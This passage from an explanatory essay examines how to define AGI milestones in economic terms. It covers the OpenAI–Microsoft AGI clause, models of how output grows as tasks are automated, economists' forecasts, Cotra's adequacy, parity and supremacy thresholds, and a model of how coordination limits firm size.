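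Running 1,000 trials would be expensive, and some would be impossible. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure AI's performance at valuable work without deploying it, or while laws and ethical concerns hold back its use. Evaluators could not let an untested system operate on a patient to see if it succeeds, for example. They could still report a range. If AI completed 500 of the 1,000 tasks, failed at 400 and could not be tested on the other 100, its share would lie between 50% and 60%, before allowing for sampling error. The width of that range shows how much the result depends on work that nobody has let AI try.

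### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had to deal with the vagueness of "AGI" in a contract worth billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Reuters suggests this was probably an easy concession at the time.

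It became harder as the models improved. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried that it would declare AGI too early. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, the clause would have put Microsoft's right to sell products based on those models in doubt.

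In 2023 the two companies reportedly agreed on a financial threshold. Citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to wording much like the charter's.

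The number came from a limit on investors' returns, which OpenAI introduced in 2019 when it set up a company that could take investment. In court documents reported by GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, called the limit "actually larger than 90% of public companies". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft aimed for a return close to the reported threshold in its planning documents from early 2023. The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them in full, than as an estimate of what a human-level machine would earn.

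One great advantage of profit as a test is that accountants already measure it and courts know how to settle disputes about it. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after rare disasters. Vague terms in these bonds led to a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and the bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotechnology companies similarly promise extra payments if regulators approve a drug by a certain date.

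Wind speed works as a trigger because stronger winds do more damage, but profit is much more weakly linked to capability. Suppose two companies each have an AI that can do all the clerks' and engineers' work in the example, at a running cost of $270,000. If they compete until the price is barely above that cost, their customers save more than $2.4 million and neither company makes much profit. A third company, with a mediocre chatbot that replaces no clerks but has a very large audience, could earn $5 billion a year from advertising and reach $100 billion in total profit in twenty years.

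A company can also change its profit without changing its AI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money in late 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. It could delay profit further by spending more on chips, or reach it sooner by cutting research. A laboratory that kept its best system for its own researchers would earn nothing from it directly. Fletcher and Vu Khan also ask what it would mean for AGI to "generate" the profit. They argue that if ordinary sales minus costs are enough, the threshold only sets how long Microsoft can benefit, perhaps about ten years.

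The reported phrase "ability to generate" might have answered some of these objections, since a system could have the ability before OpenAI had earned the money. Past profit is a poor measure of capability, and potential profit is somewhat closer, but a threshold based on potential profit is very hard to check. Instead of simply looking up past profit in the accounts, the two companies would have had to agree on a forecast of sales, prices and competition for a product that might not yet be on the market.

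### From a panel to fixed dates

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the standard they would apply. A panel would have been fairer to Microsoft than letting OpenAI decide alone, but its members would still have had to choose between counting jobs and counting wages, or between past and potential profit, unless the unpublished contract specified which to use.

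The new agreement also made the verdict less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But OpenAI would still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, about 20% according to Reuters, until the panel verified AGI. On annual revenue of $20 billion, a positive verdict would have saved OpenAI roughly $4 billion a year and cost Microsoft the same amount.

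The two chief executives publicly used very different standards. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Earlier that year, Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the real benchmark. Growth is a better measure than profit in one respect, because neither company could change it by adjusting its own spending. But each man's standard also suited his company. OpenAI could have asked to stop paying Microsoft if AGI had already been built, while Microsoft could have expected payments for many years if AGI required 10% growth.

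In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they amended the contract so that it no longer relied on that definition. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the deal ended the panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce AGI. By the time Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" that September, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached.

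According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies reopened their agreement because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach the existing contract. The removal therefore doesn't show that they had tried the panel and found that it failed. But when they renegotiated, they chose dates and a cap over any definition of AGI, including one based on profit.

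Another contract may still contain an AGI trigger. Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. The filings described by GeekWire list a public offering as one event that can oblige Amazon to invest more. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon must buy all its remaining shares within five business days. The definition of that event is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it refers to AGI or how anyone would test for it.

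## How much does output change when half, nine-tenths or all tasks are automated?

A wage-weighted task share measures how much paid work AI can do, but not how much more the economy would produce if AI did it. Forecasts of the effect on output differ widely. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom, contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, projects growth of 10–20% a year, while the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.5% in total over a decade. They disagree partly about how much work AI will take over, but a forecast also depends on how much the remaining human work limits output.

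### Tasks that need each other

Economists usually model automation by treating output as a combination of many tasks. Building a house, for example, takes plans and bricklaying. Suppose a firm with five planners and five bricklayers builds ten houses a year. Then AI starts drawing plans instantly and for free. If every house needs one set of plans and a fixed amount of bricklaying, unlimited plans alone don't produce extra houses. But the five planners can learn to lay bricks, and with ten bricklayers the firm builds twenty houses. Automating half the work has doubled output, and further improvements in the plans won't raise it again.

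Bricklaying is now a bottleneck, a task that AI cannot do and that limits the gain from automating the others. Economists also call such a task a weak link.

Most work is less rigid than this. Better plans, for instance, might save bricklayers some time by preventing mistakes. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If plans become 10% cheaper relative to bricklaying, builders will use roughly σ × 10% more planning for each hour of bricklaying. When σ is 0, builders use the two in fixed proportions. When σ is 1, their use of planning rises as fast as its price falls, so its share of their spending stays the same. Below 1, the cheaper task takes a shrinking share of spending and the scarce task holds output back. Above 1, builders could manage without bricklayers if plans were cheap enough. That is absurd for houses,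 but a σ above 1 may be reasonable for two brands of brick.

### The ceiling on output

A standard formula combines the tasks. Let *Yᵢ* be the amount of task *i* that gets done, and suppose all tasks are equally important. For σ between 0 and 1, output is

*Y* = (average of *Yᵢ*^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

The negative power gives the scarcest tasks the most influence. Suppose *L* workers spread themselves evenly over the tasks, and we choose units so that output is also *L*. Suppose AI then makes a share *f* of the tasks free and unlimited.

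1. For each automated task, *Yᵢ* grows without limit, so *Yᵢ*^(−*k*) shrinks to zero. Only the other tasks, a share 1 − *f*, still count in the average.
2. All the workers move to those tasks, so the amount done of each rises from *L* to *L* ÷ (1 − *f*).
3. Output becomes ((1 − *f*) × (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^(−*k*))^(−1/*k*), which simplifies to *L* × (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output therefore rises by a factor of (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)). If some tasks matter more than others, *f* is the share of spending that goes to the automated tasks, rather than the share of tasks that are automated. In a simple economy where workers do everything for the same hourly wage, this spending share is the wage-weighted task share.

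| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

These figures are upper limits, for two reasons. First, AI needs chips and electricity, so its work is never free. Suppose σ is 0 and AI does 90% of tasks at a tenth of the old cost. Producing the same output then costs 10% + 9% = 19% of what it used to, so the same resources can produce about 5.3 times as much rather than ten times.

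Second, the displaced workers may not move to the remaining tasks. An accountant can't retrain as a nurse in a month, and may not want to. If nobody moves, each figure in the table has to be multiplied by 1 − *f*. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. At σ = 0, it doesn't rise, because the firm has the same five bricklayers as before.

The table also describes a change in the level of output, not a lasting growth rate. If output rises tenfold over 25 years, it grows by an average of 9.6% a year. Once the economy reaches the ceiling, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

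But a ceiling on output can be very high. If output rose a hundredfold over 25 years, it would grow 20% a year, enough to meet Cotra's definition of transformative AI while people still did a tenth of the original tasks. Bottlenecks alone therefore don't rule out extraordinary growth for a generation. Whether it happens depends on σ, on whether workers move between tasks and on how quickly AI takes over the other tasks.

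### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Part of their evidence is a large literature on how easily firms substitute machines for workers, from which they cite estimates of about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also reflect firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise.

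The other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computing has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. Computing became so cheap that firms spent a smaller share of their money on it even while using far more. This shows that σ was below 1 for computing, but not that it is 0.3 for everything AI might do.

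The ceiling on output depends heavily on the exact value of σ. With 90% of tasks automated, it is 27 times current output if σ is 0.3 but more than 2,000 times if σ is 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that many arguments against very fast growth only work if σ is small, possibly smaller than many published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour.

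Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much GDP would rise if AI did some kinds of work with infinite productivity and nobody changed jobs. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and automating it completely would raise GDP by 2% if σ is 0.5 and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Automating cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, but would more than triple it at σ = 0.75. The lower figures are surprisingly small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. They would be larger if the displaced office workers found other useful work.

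### When machines can make more machines

When *f* reaches 100%, no human task is left to limit output, so the formula no longer gives a finite ceiling. Output remains finite because someone or something still has to build the machines. Growth is then limited by the supply of machines rather than workers, but an economy can increase that supply by producing more machines.

In an ordinary economy, each added machine eventually adds less output because there are too few people to work with the machines. Under full automation, machines don't need workers, so doubling the number of machines can double output. Suppose $100 worth of machines produce $40 of goods a year, their owners reinvest a fifth of that, or $8, and $5 worth of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 3% a year, and output grows at the same rate.

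That is no faster than growth today. But if the machines also get 5% more productive every year, growth starts at about 8%. After 20 years, $100 of machines that once produced $40 of goods a year produces $106, so reinvesting a fifth of output adds about 21% to the stock, or 16% after subtracting wear. Adding the 5% productivity gain brings growth to about 21% a year, and growth keeps rising. If machines also do the research that improves machines, the 5% rate of improvement increases as the economy grows.

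Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) were among the first to work through this for AI. As Jones and Tonetti summarise their model, bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In some of these models, "explosive" means that income becomes infinite by a particular date. No real economy could do that, so something the model leaves out, such as energy, land or raw materials, would become the new bottleneck.

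Some models already include one possible bottleneck, physical capital such as computers and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that this capital would replace human thinking as the bottleneck once AI could do every essential task. How quickly growth accelerated would then depend partly on how many existing machines AI could operate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider many objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks like this one, and still think that if AI can do nearly all tasks, such growth is about as likely as not by 2100.

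### Simulating the path to full automation

Economists can also use models to estimate how long the change might take. Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation had contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different decades. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of later growth in productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would not have happened. They call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic". Their result depends on the advantage of machines over people, which almost disappears in private business if the estimated pace of automation is halved.

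They then simulated two futures. In the first, machines across the economy keep improving as fast as they have in private business. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its previous trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

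In the same simulations, Jones and Tonetti compared a case in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3% of tasks. In the slower version, the two paths look the same for 75 years. After that, growth explodes with full automation but falls to a low rate if people keep 3% of tasks. With full automation, the owners of machines end up receiving all income. If people keep 3% of tasks, machines become so abundant that their owners' share of income falls to zero and workers receive all of it.

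These figures are preliminary and have already changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response from earlier in March, quotes them as output only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion some time after 2100. By July, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was citing growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Its own prediction is at least 30%, because it assumes automation will happen sooner.

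The March response makes the more basic criticism that in Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks. Real firms would have a strong incentive to target them, since a bottleneck takes a growing share of spending. The model also has no separate category for AI agents, which might act as additional workers and multiply much faster than people.

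Both changes would probably speed up growth, but a high price for a task doesn't guarantee that anyone will automate it. Childcare and nursing have been expensive for decades, and nobody has automated most of either. Work that is hard to improve becomes relatively expensive as everything else gets cheaper, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) represents AI in more detail. Its three parts form a loop:

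- **AI development:** Investment buys chips and research, which increase "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- **Automation:** More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running it provides more digital workers for each task.
- **The economy:** People, AI and other capital produce output, and part of that output pays for more AI.

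Because of this loop, partial automation matters more than the ceiling formula implies. In a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, a 10% increase in output is worth $3 trillion a year. Even if bottlenecks stopped AI from raising output further for now, some of that money could pay for the chips and research needed to automate the next tasks.

*GATE* also compares two extreme cases, one where displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks and one where they leave the workforce for good. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, but Epoch AI didn't model the cases in between because it would have had to model which tasks workers expect AI to automate next.

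The model also uses a fixed list of tasks and does not distinguish physical from mental work, so it cannot represent AI that can solve physics problems but can't do laundry. It assumes a planner who invests in AI to benefit society as a whole and who, in the basic version, knows what the investment will achieve. Real investors don't know this, and *GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty, which would probably slow investment.

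### Acemoglu's small number

Acemoglu reached a far lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a rule that works for small changes whatever the value of σ: the productivity gain equals the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work.

| Step | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% |
| Part of it that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
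| Share of all work affected (20% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs for that work | 27% |
| Saving on total costs, since labour is only part of them | 15% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years (4.6% × 15%) | 0.7% |

He then reduced the result to about 0.55%, because the evidence on savings came mostly from easy tasks with clear measures of success. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1% a year.

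Several of these inputs are now out of date. The 20% came from ratings of what language models could do at the time of GPT-4. The 23% came from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time. But *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling at least tenfold a year. The 27% came from experiments in which people worked with early AI assistants, whereas today's agents can complete some tasks alone. When GPT-6 Astra solved day-long physics calculations for $2.33 each, the saving on an expert's pay was well over 95%. (Those problems had answers that a computer could check, so they are also the kind of task that Acemoglu warns against generalising from.)

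The result depends heavily on the inputs. If AI affected 25% of work and halved its cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 12.5%, or about 1.2% a year for a decade. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one that Anthropic made in the same framework, based on records of how people use its model Claude. Anthropic's figure was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, at least ten times as high. It may be too optimistic, because people choose to use Claude for tasks it does well, but it shows that the framework doesn't always give a small number.

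In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argues, reasonably, that a demonstration can overstate what AI will do reliably in a complicated job, and the decade his forecast covers is far from over. For really large gains from automation, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI". He and the people who expect explosive growth therefore agree that automating nearly everything would be very different from automating a little.

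His method can't describe that difference because it works well only for small changes. If AI did half of all work at no cost, multiplying 50% by a 100% saving would give a gain of 50%. The ceiling formula gives at least 100%, provided the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

### What economists expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked them to forecast the American economy under three scenarios with different rates of AI progress, each defined by what AI could do by 2030 at the same cost and reliability as people.

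| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI could do | Average probability from economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers; help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

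The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year both just before 2030 and just before 2050. Under the rapid scenario, the figures rose to 3.3% and 3.5%. In that scenario, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% now to 55% by 2050. The study's "AI experts", a group that combined AI company employees and policy researchers, expected somewhat faster growth, reaching 5.3% by 2050 under rapid progress, but no group's median was close to 30%.

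The rapid scenario comes close to making it feasible to automate most tasks. Yet growth of 3.5% would make the economy in 2050 only 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. The ceiling formula gives the same increase even at σ = 0 once AI does a fifth of all work, so bottlenecks between tasks can't be the only reason for the low forecasts. The economists' most common written explanation was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the time needed to build power stations and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none has.

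The economists may also have relied too much on the past, since the survey prominently displayed historical growth beside each question. They were less certain than the median suggests. The typical economist gave a range of 1% to 7% for growth just before 2050 under rapid progress.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues also measured where the spread in the forecasts came from. They combined all the economists' probabilities for growth just before 2030 and divided the variance, a measure of that spread, into four parts.

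| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Differences between the AI scenarios account for only about 5% of the variance, and nearly all of that 5% comes from each economist's own uncertainty. About 98% of the disagreement between economists is about what AI would do to the economy, and 2% is about how capable AI will be. This contradicts Cunningham (2025), who concluded that people disagree mainly about AI progress and much less about economics.

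The scenarios account for a small share of the variance partly because the economists expected growth to differ by only about a percentage point between scenarios, so the result doesn't show that AI's capability matters little. If they had expected 30% growth under rapid progress, and still given rapid progress a 14% chance, the scenario would have accounted for nearly all the variance.

The scenarios are also broad. Two economists who imagine the rapid scenario may differ on whether people still do a tenth of the work or none of it. The analysis would count this as a disagreement about economics, although the ceiling formula shows that output depends heavily on that last tenth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect was limited, because the written explanations suggested that people had understood the scenarios in similar ways. The scenarios also describe AI only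 in 2030, so an economist forecasting for 2050 could expect slow progress until 2030 and full automation by 2045.

Two economists might agree on when AI will outperform every paralegal and programmer but disagree about whether growth will then be 1% or 7%. A date for AGI would not capture most of their disagreement. They would need to forecast the economic outcome separately, ideally by answering a conditional question such as "If AI can do 90% of paid work by 2035, how fast will output grow in the following decade?" Their answers would show whether they disagreed about the technology or about its effects.

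### Does "most" matter more than the last few tasks?

In the ceiling formula, the ceiling rises by the same factor each time the share of work that still needs people halves. The factor is 2 if σ is 0 and 4 if σ is 0.5. This means 50% is not a special threshold. Going from no automation to 50% has the same proportional effect as going from 98% to 99%, even though it automates fifty times as many tasks. Each of the last tasks automated therefore raises the ceiling far more than each of the first.

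Historical data support this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did more than half of the tasks in private business by 1975 and 81% in 2023, yet growth in income per person stayed at about 2% a year throughout. Automation was still a very large change for the people whose tasks disappeared. A majority threshold is therefore useful for estimating how many workers will have to find different work, but it is a poor predictor of when growth will accelerate.

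The speed of automation matters as well as the threshold. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business the share of tasks left to people has been shrinking by about 2% a year. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers what would happen if that share halved every six months instead, in line with rapid progress on software tasks. AI would then go from doing half the tasks in an industry to 97% in two years. The post calls this assumption extremely aggressive, since it ignores how slowly firms adopt new tools. But the example shows why a forecaster should give dates for 50%, 90% and 99% automation together. The economy has little time to adjust if those dates span two years, while a change spread over forty years may look much like past automation.

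Explosive growth may not require automating every last task. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth explodes even if people always do some of the work, as long as their share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

The effect on output also depends on which tasks remain. Every task in Jones and Tonetti's formula is essential, so a shortage of any one of them can hold back the whole economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which only some tasks are bottlenecks, and people may be left with work that growth doesn't depend on. In that model, total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but workers' share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power expands.

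AI that did 95% of paid work could transform the economy, or the work left to people could limit its effect. Output could go on growing with the same number of plays if only people could act on stage, but a shortage of electricians would delay every new factory and data centre if wiring buildings still required people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of these weak links. A milestone meant to predict growth should therefore use a high threshold, such as 90% or 99% of paid work, and also require that the remaining work does not hold back the rest.

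## Should the milestone be set for a task, a firm or a whole sector?

A wage-weighted task share measures AI on each task separately, but people do most paid work in teams, and much of it takes months. An AI could pass a test on every task in a firm and still be unable to run the firm. Suppose an accounts department closes its books each month in 20 steps, and an AI gets each step right 97% of the time. If every step depends on the one before and nobody checks the results, the AI gets the whole job right only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

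Mistakes don't have to accumulate like this if the AI can find and correct them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two software projects that would each take one person 3 to 30 years. Models from early 2026 did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, because they could write tests and keep revising their code until it passed. They also chose some priorities badly and tended to stop too early, and the post's author had to push them to continue. Poor judgment of this kind did more damage on work that was hard to test.

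A list of tasks also leaves out the work of deciding what the tasks should be. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* gives the example of Scalyr, a software company that lost its largest customer while struggling to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real strength was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply. This had been a minor detail in the original plan, and the team spent several years building on it. An evaluator could add "choose a new strategy" to the list, but might need years to judge whether the strategy was good.

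### Removing the people

Another approach is to ignore the tasks and ask how much a whole sector would produce without people. Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier defined transformative AI by economic growth and now works at METR, called for clearer milestones than AGI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Later that year, in *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, Planned Obsolescence set out three thresholds for any sector:

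- **Adequacy:** With no people, the machines still produce something.
- **Parity:** Losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** Removing the people would increase output.

Farming hasn't even reached adequacy. Farmers have far more machines than they had in the year 1000, but if everyone stopped farming tomorrow, the tractors would stand still and output would fall by 100%. Cotra guesses that removing the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each produce far less without the other. Machines might do nearly all the work on a modern farm when measured by the number of tasks, but they can't grow anything without people.

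Chess is past supremacy, because a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner. A partner who accepts every move the computer suggests does no harm to its play, but still costs money.

Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy when she wrote. She expected that if AI agents replaced every researcher and engineer, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she wasn't sure, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

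Parity is closer to a choice a company might face. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone uses a similar choice between keeping software engineers and keeping AI. A forecaster who uses parity has to define "losing the AIs", since companies used some AI long before chatbots. Redwood Research solves this by asking whether a company would be better off firing all the people or going back to the AI of 2020.

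The forecaster also has to say how long the people are gone. A fleet of driverless taxis might work normally for an evening without staff, then fail within days as the cars needed cleaning and repair. It would look adequate or better in a one-evening test but not in a one-year test.

These thresholds can give a very different picture from the share of work that AI does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) estimates when AI will do 99% of AI research and development, which most of its 40 simulated paths reach by the early to mid-2030s. That share doesn't measure how much progress still depends on people. If AI couldn't do the last 1% at all and research depended on it, removing the people would stop progress, and AI would not even be adequate. But AI would be well past parity if it could do that 1% nearly as well as people, because removing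 them would then hardly matter.

### Dates for AI research and AI production

Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives the six milestones of her title. She expects these two sectors to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI.

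She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity a couple of years later. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she thought supremacy would follow within a year. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, including operating robots and mining, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mainly require building enough robots. According to Redwood Research, her median dates are early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

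On these estimates, counting from early 2026, adequacy in AI research is about two years away, parity four and supremacy five. Using parity instead of adequacy would therefore double the length of Cotra's forecast, and using supremacy would multiply it by two and a half, with no change in her view of AI. Cotra writes that changing the definition of powerful AI can "double or triple" a forecast that is only a few years long. The three years between adequacy and supremacy would make little difference to someone who expected adequacy in fifty years.

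Her own definition had this problem. Earlier in 2026 she had defined full automation of AI research as the point when firing all the technical staff at the leading company would slow progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary and places it somewhat beyond parity. The Redwood post gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance of meeting a much stricter threshold, a slowdown of only about 5%. The exact percentage matters little to a forecaster who expects AI to move quickly from one threshold to the other.

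The same author's median dates are later than Cotra's, at early 2031 for AI research and late 2034 for a version of AI production that also includes winning wars. The author also warns against subtracting one median from another to estimate the wait between two milestones. Suppose the first milestone is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 10 years, and the second is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 8. The median is 4 years for the first step and 2 for the second, but the median of the nine possible totals is 10. Subtracting 4 from 10 gives six years, three times the median wait. Cotra may therefore expect a shorter wait than the two and a half years her dates for parity seem to imply.

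### Could AI run its own factories?

Cotra's dates for AI production are much more controversial than her dates for research. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that if all humans died, AI systems could maintain themselves and keep increasing their numbers. This is close to adequacy in AI production. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

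Lee's doubts come from his reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He expects that even after someone builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, it will take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones. Cotra replies that the main limit on robots is their "brains", which AI companies are improving quickly.

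They also disagree about the last few tasks. Cotra suggests an easier milestone, in which AI directs a few thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces while robots do the rest. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine to do the other 1%, and the same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces worldwide. If he is right, a small share of tasks can require many people.

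Some of the necessary knowledge may also not be in any textbook. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and manuals remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this unwritten knowledge because that would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at working things out by trial and error.

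Clara Collier, who interviewed them, said that any milestone based on a sector is hard to define because chips depend on ores, transport and thousands of components, which makes it unclear where AI production ends. If the sector includes only chip factories, machines could reach adequacy while people still mined the quartz. If it includes every supplier, machines would have to be able to run much of the world economy. A forecaster needs to list which inputs people may still supply, because that list could move the date by decades.

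### Competence and coordination

A firm is a more manageable unit than a sector, and it is where people usually combine tasks into a product. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) offers a theory of why AI that does well on individual tasks may change firms very little. Alex Imas and Andrew Koh are economists at Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg is the company's co-founder who forecasts "minimal AGI". Their model separates competence from coordination. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how large a firm can usefully grow.

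In their main example, a firm with *m* workers produces this much per worker:

output per worker = *L* × e^(1.75*m* ÷ (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

*L* is the team's competence and *c* is its average coordination. The middle term represents the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term represents the cost of meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals. As long as *c* is below 1, that cost keeps growing as the firm adds workers, so output per worker peaks at a best size:

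best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

| Average coordination | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |

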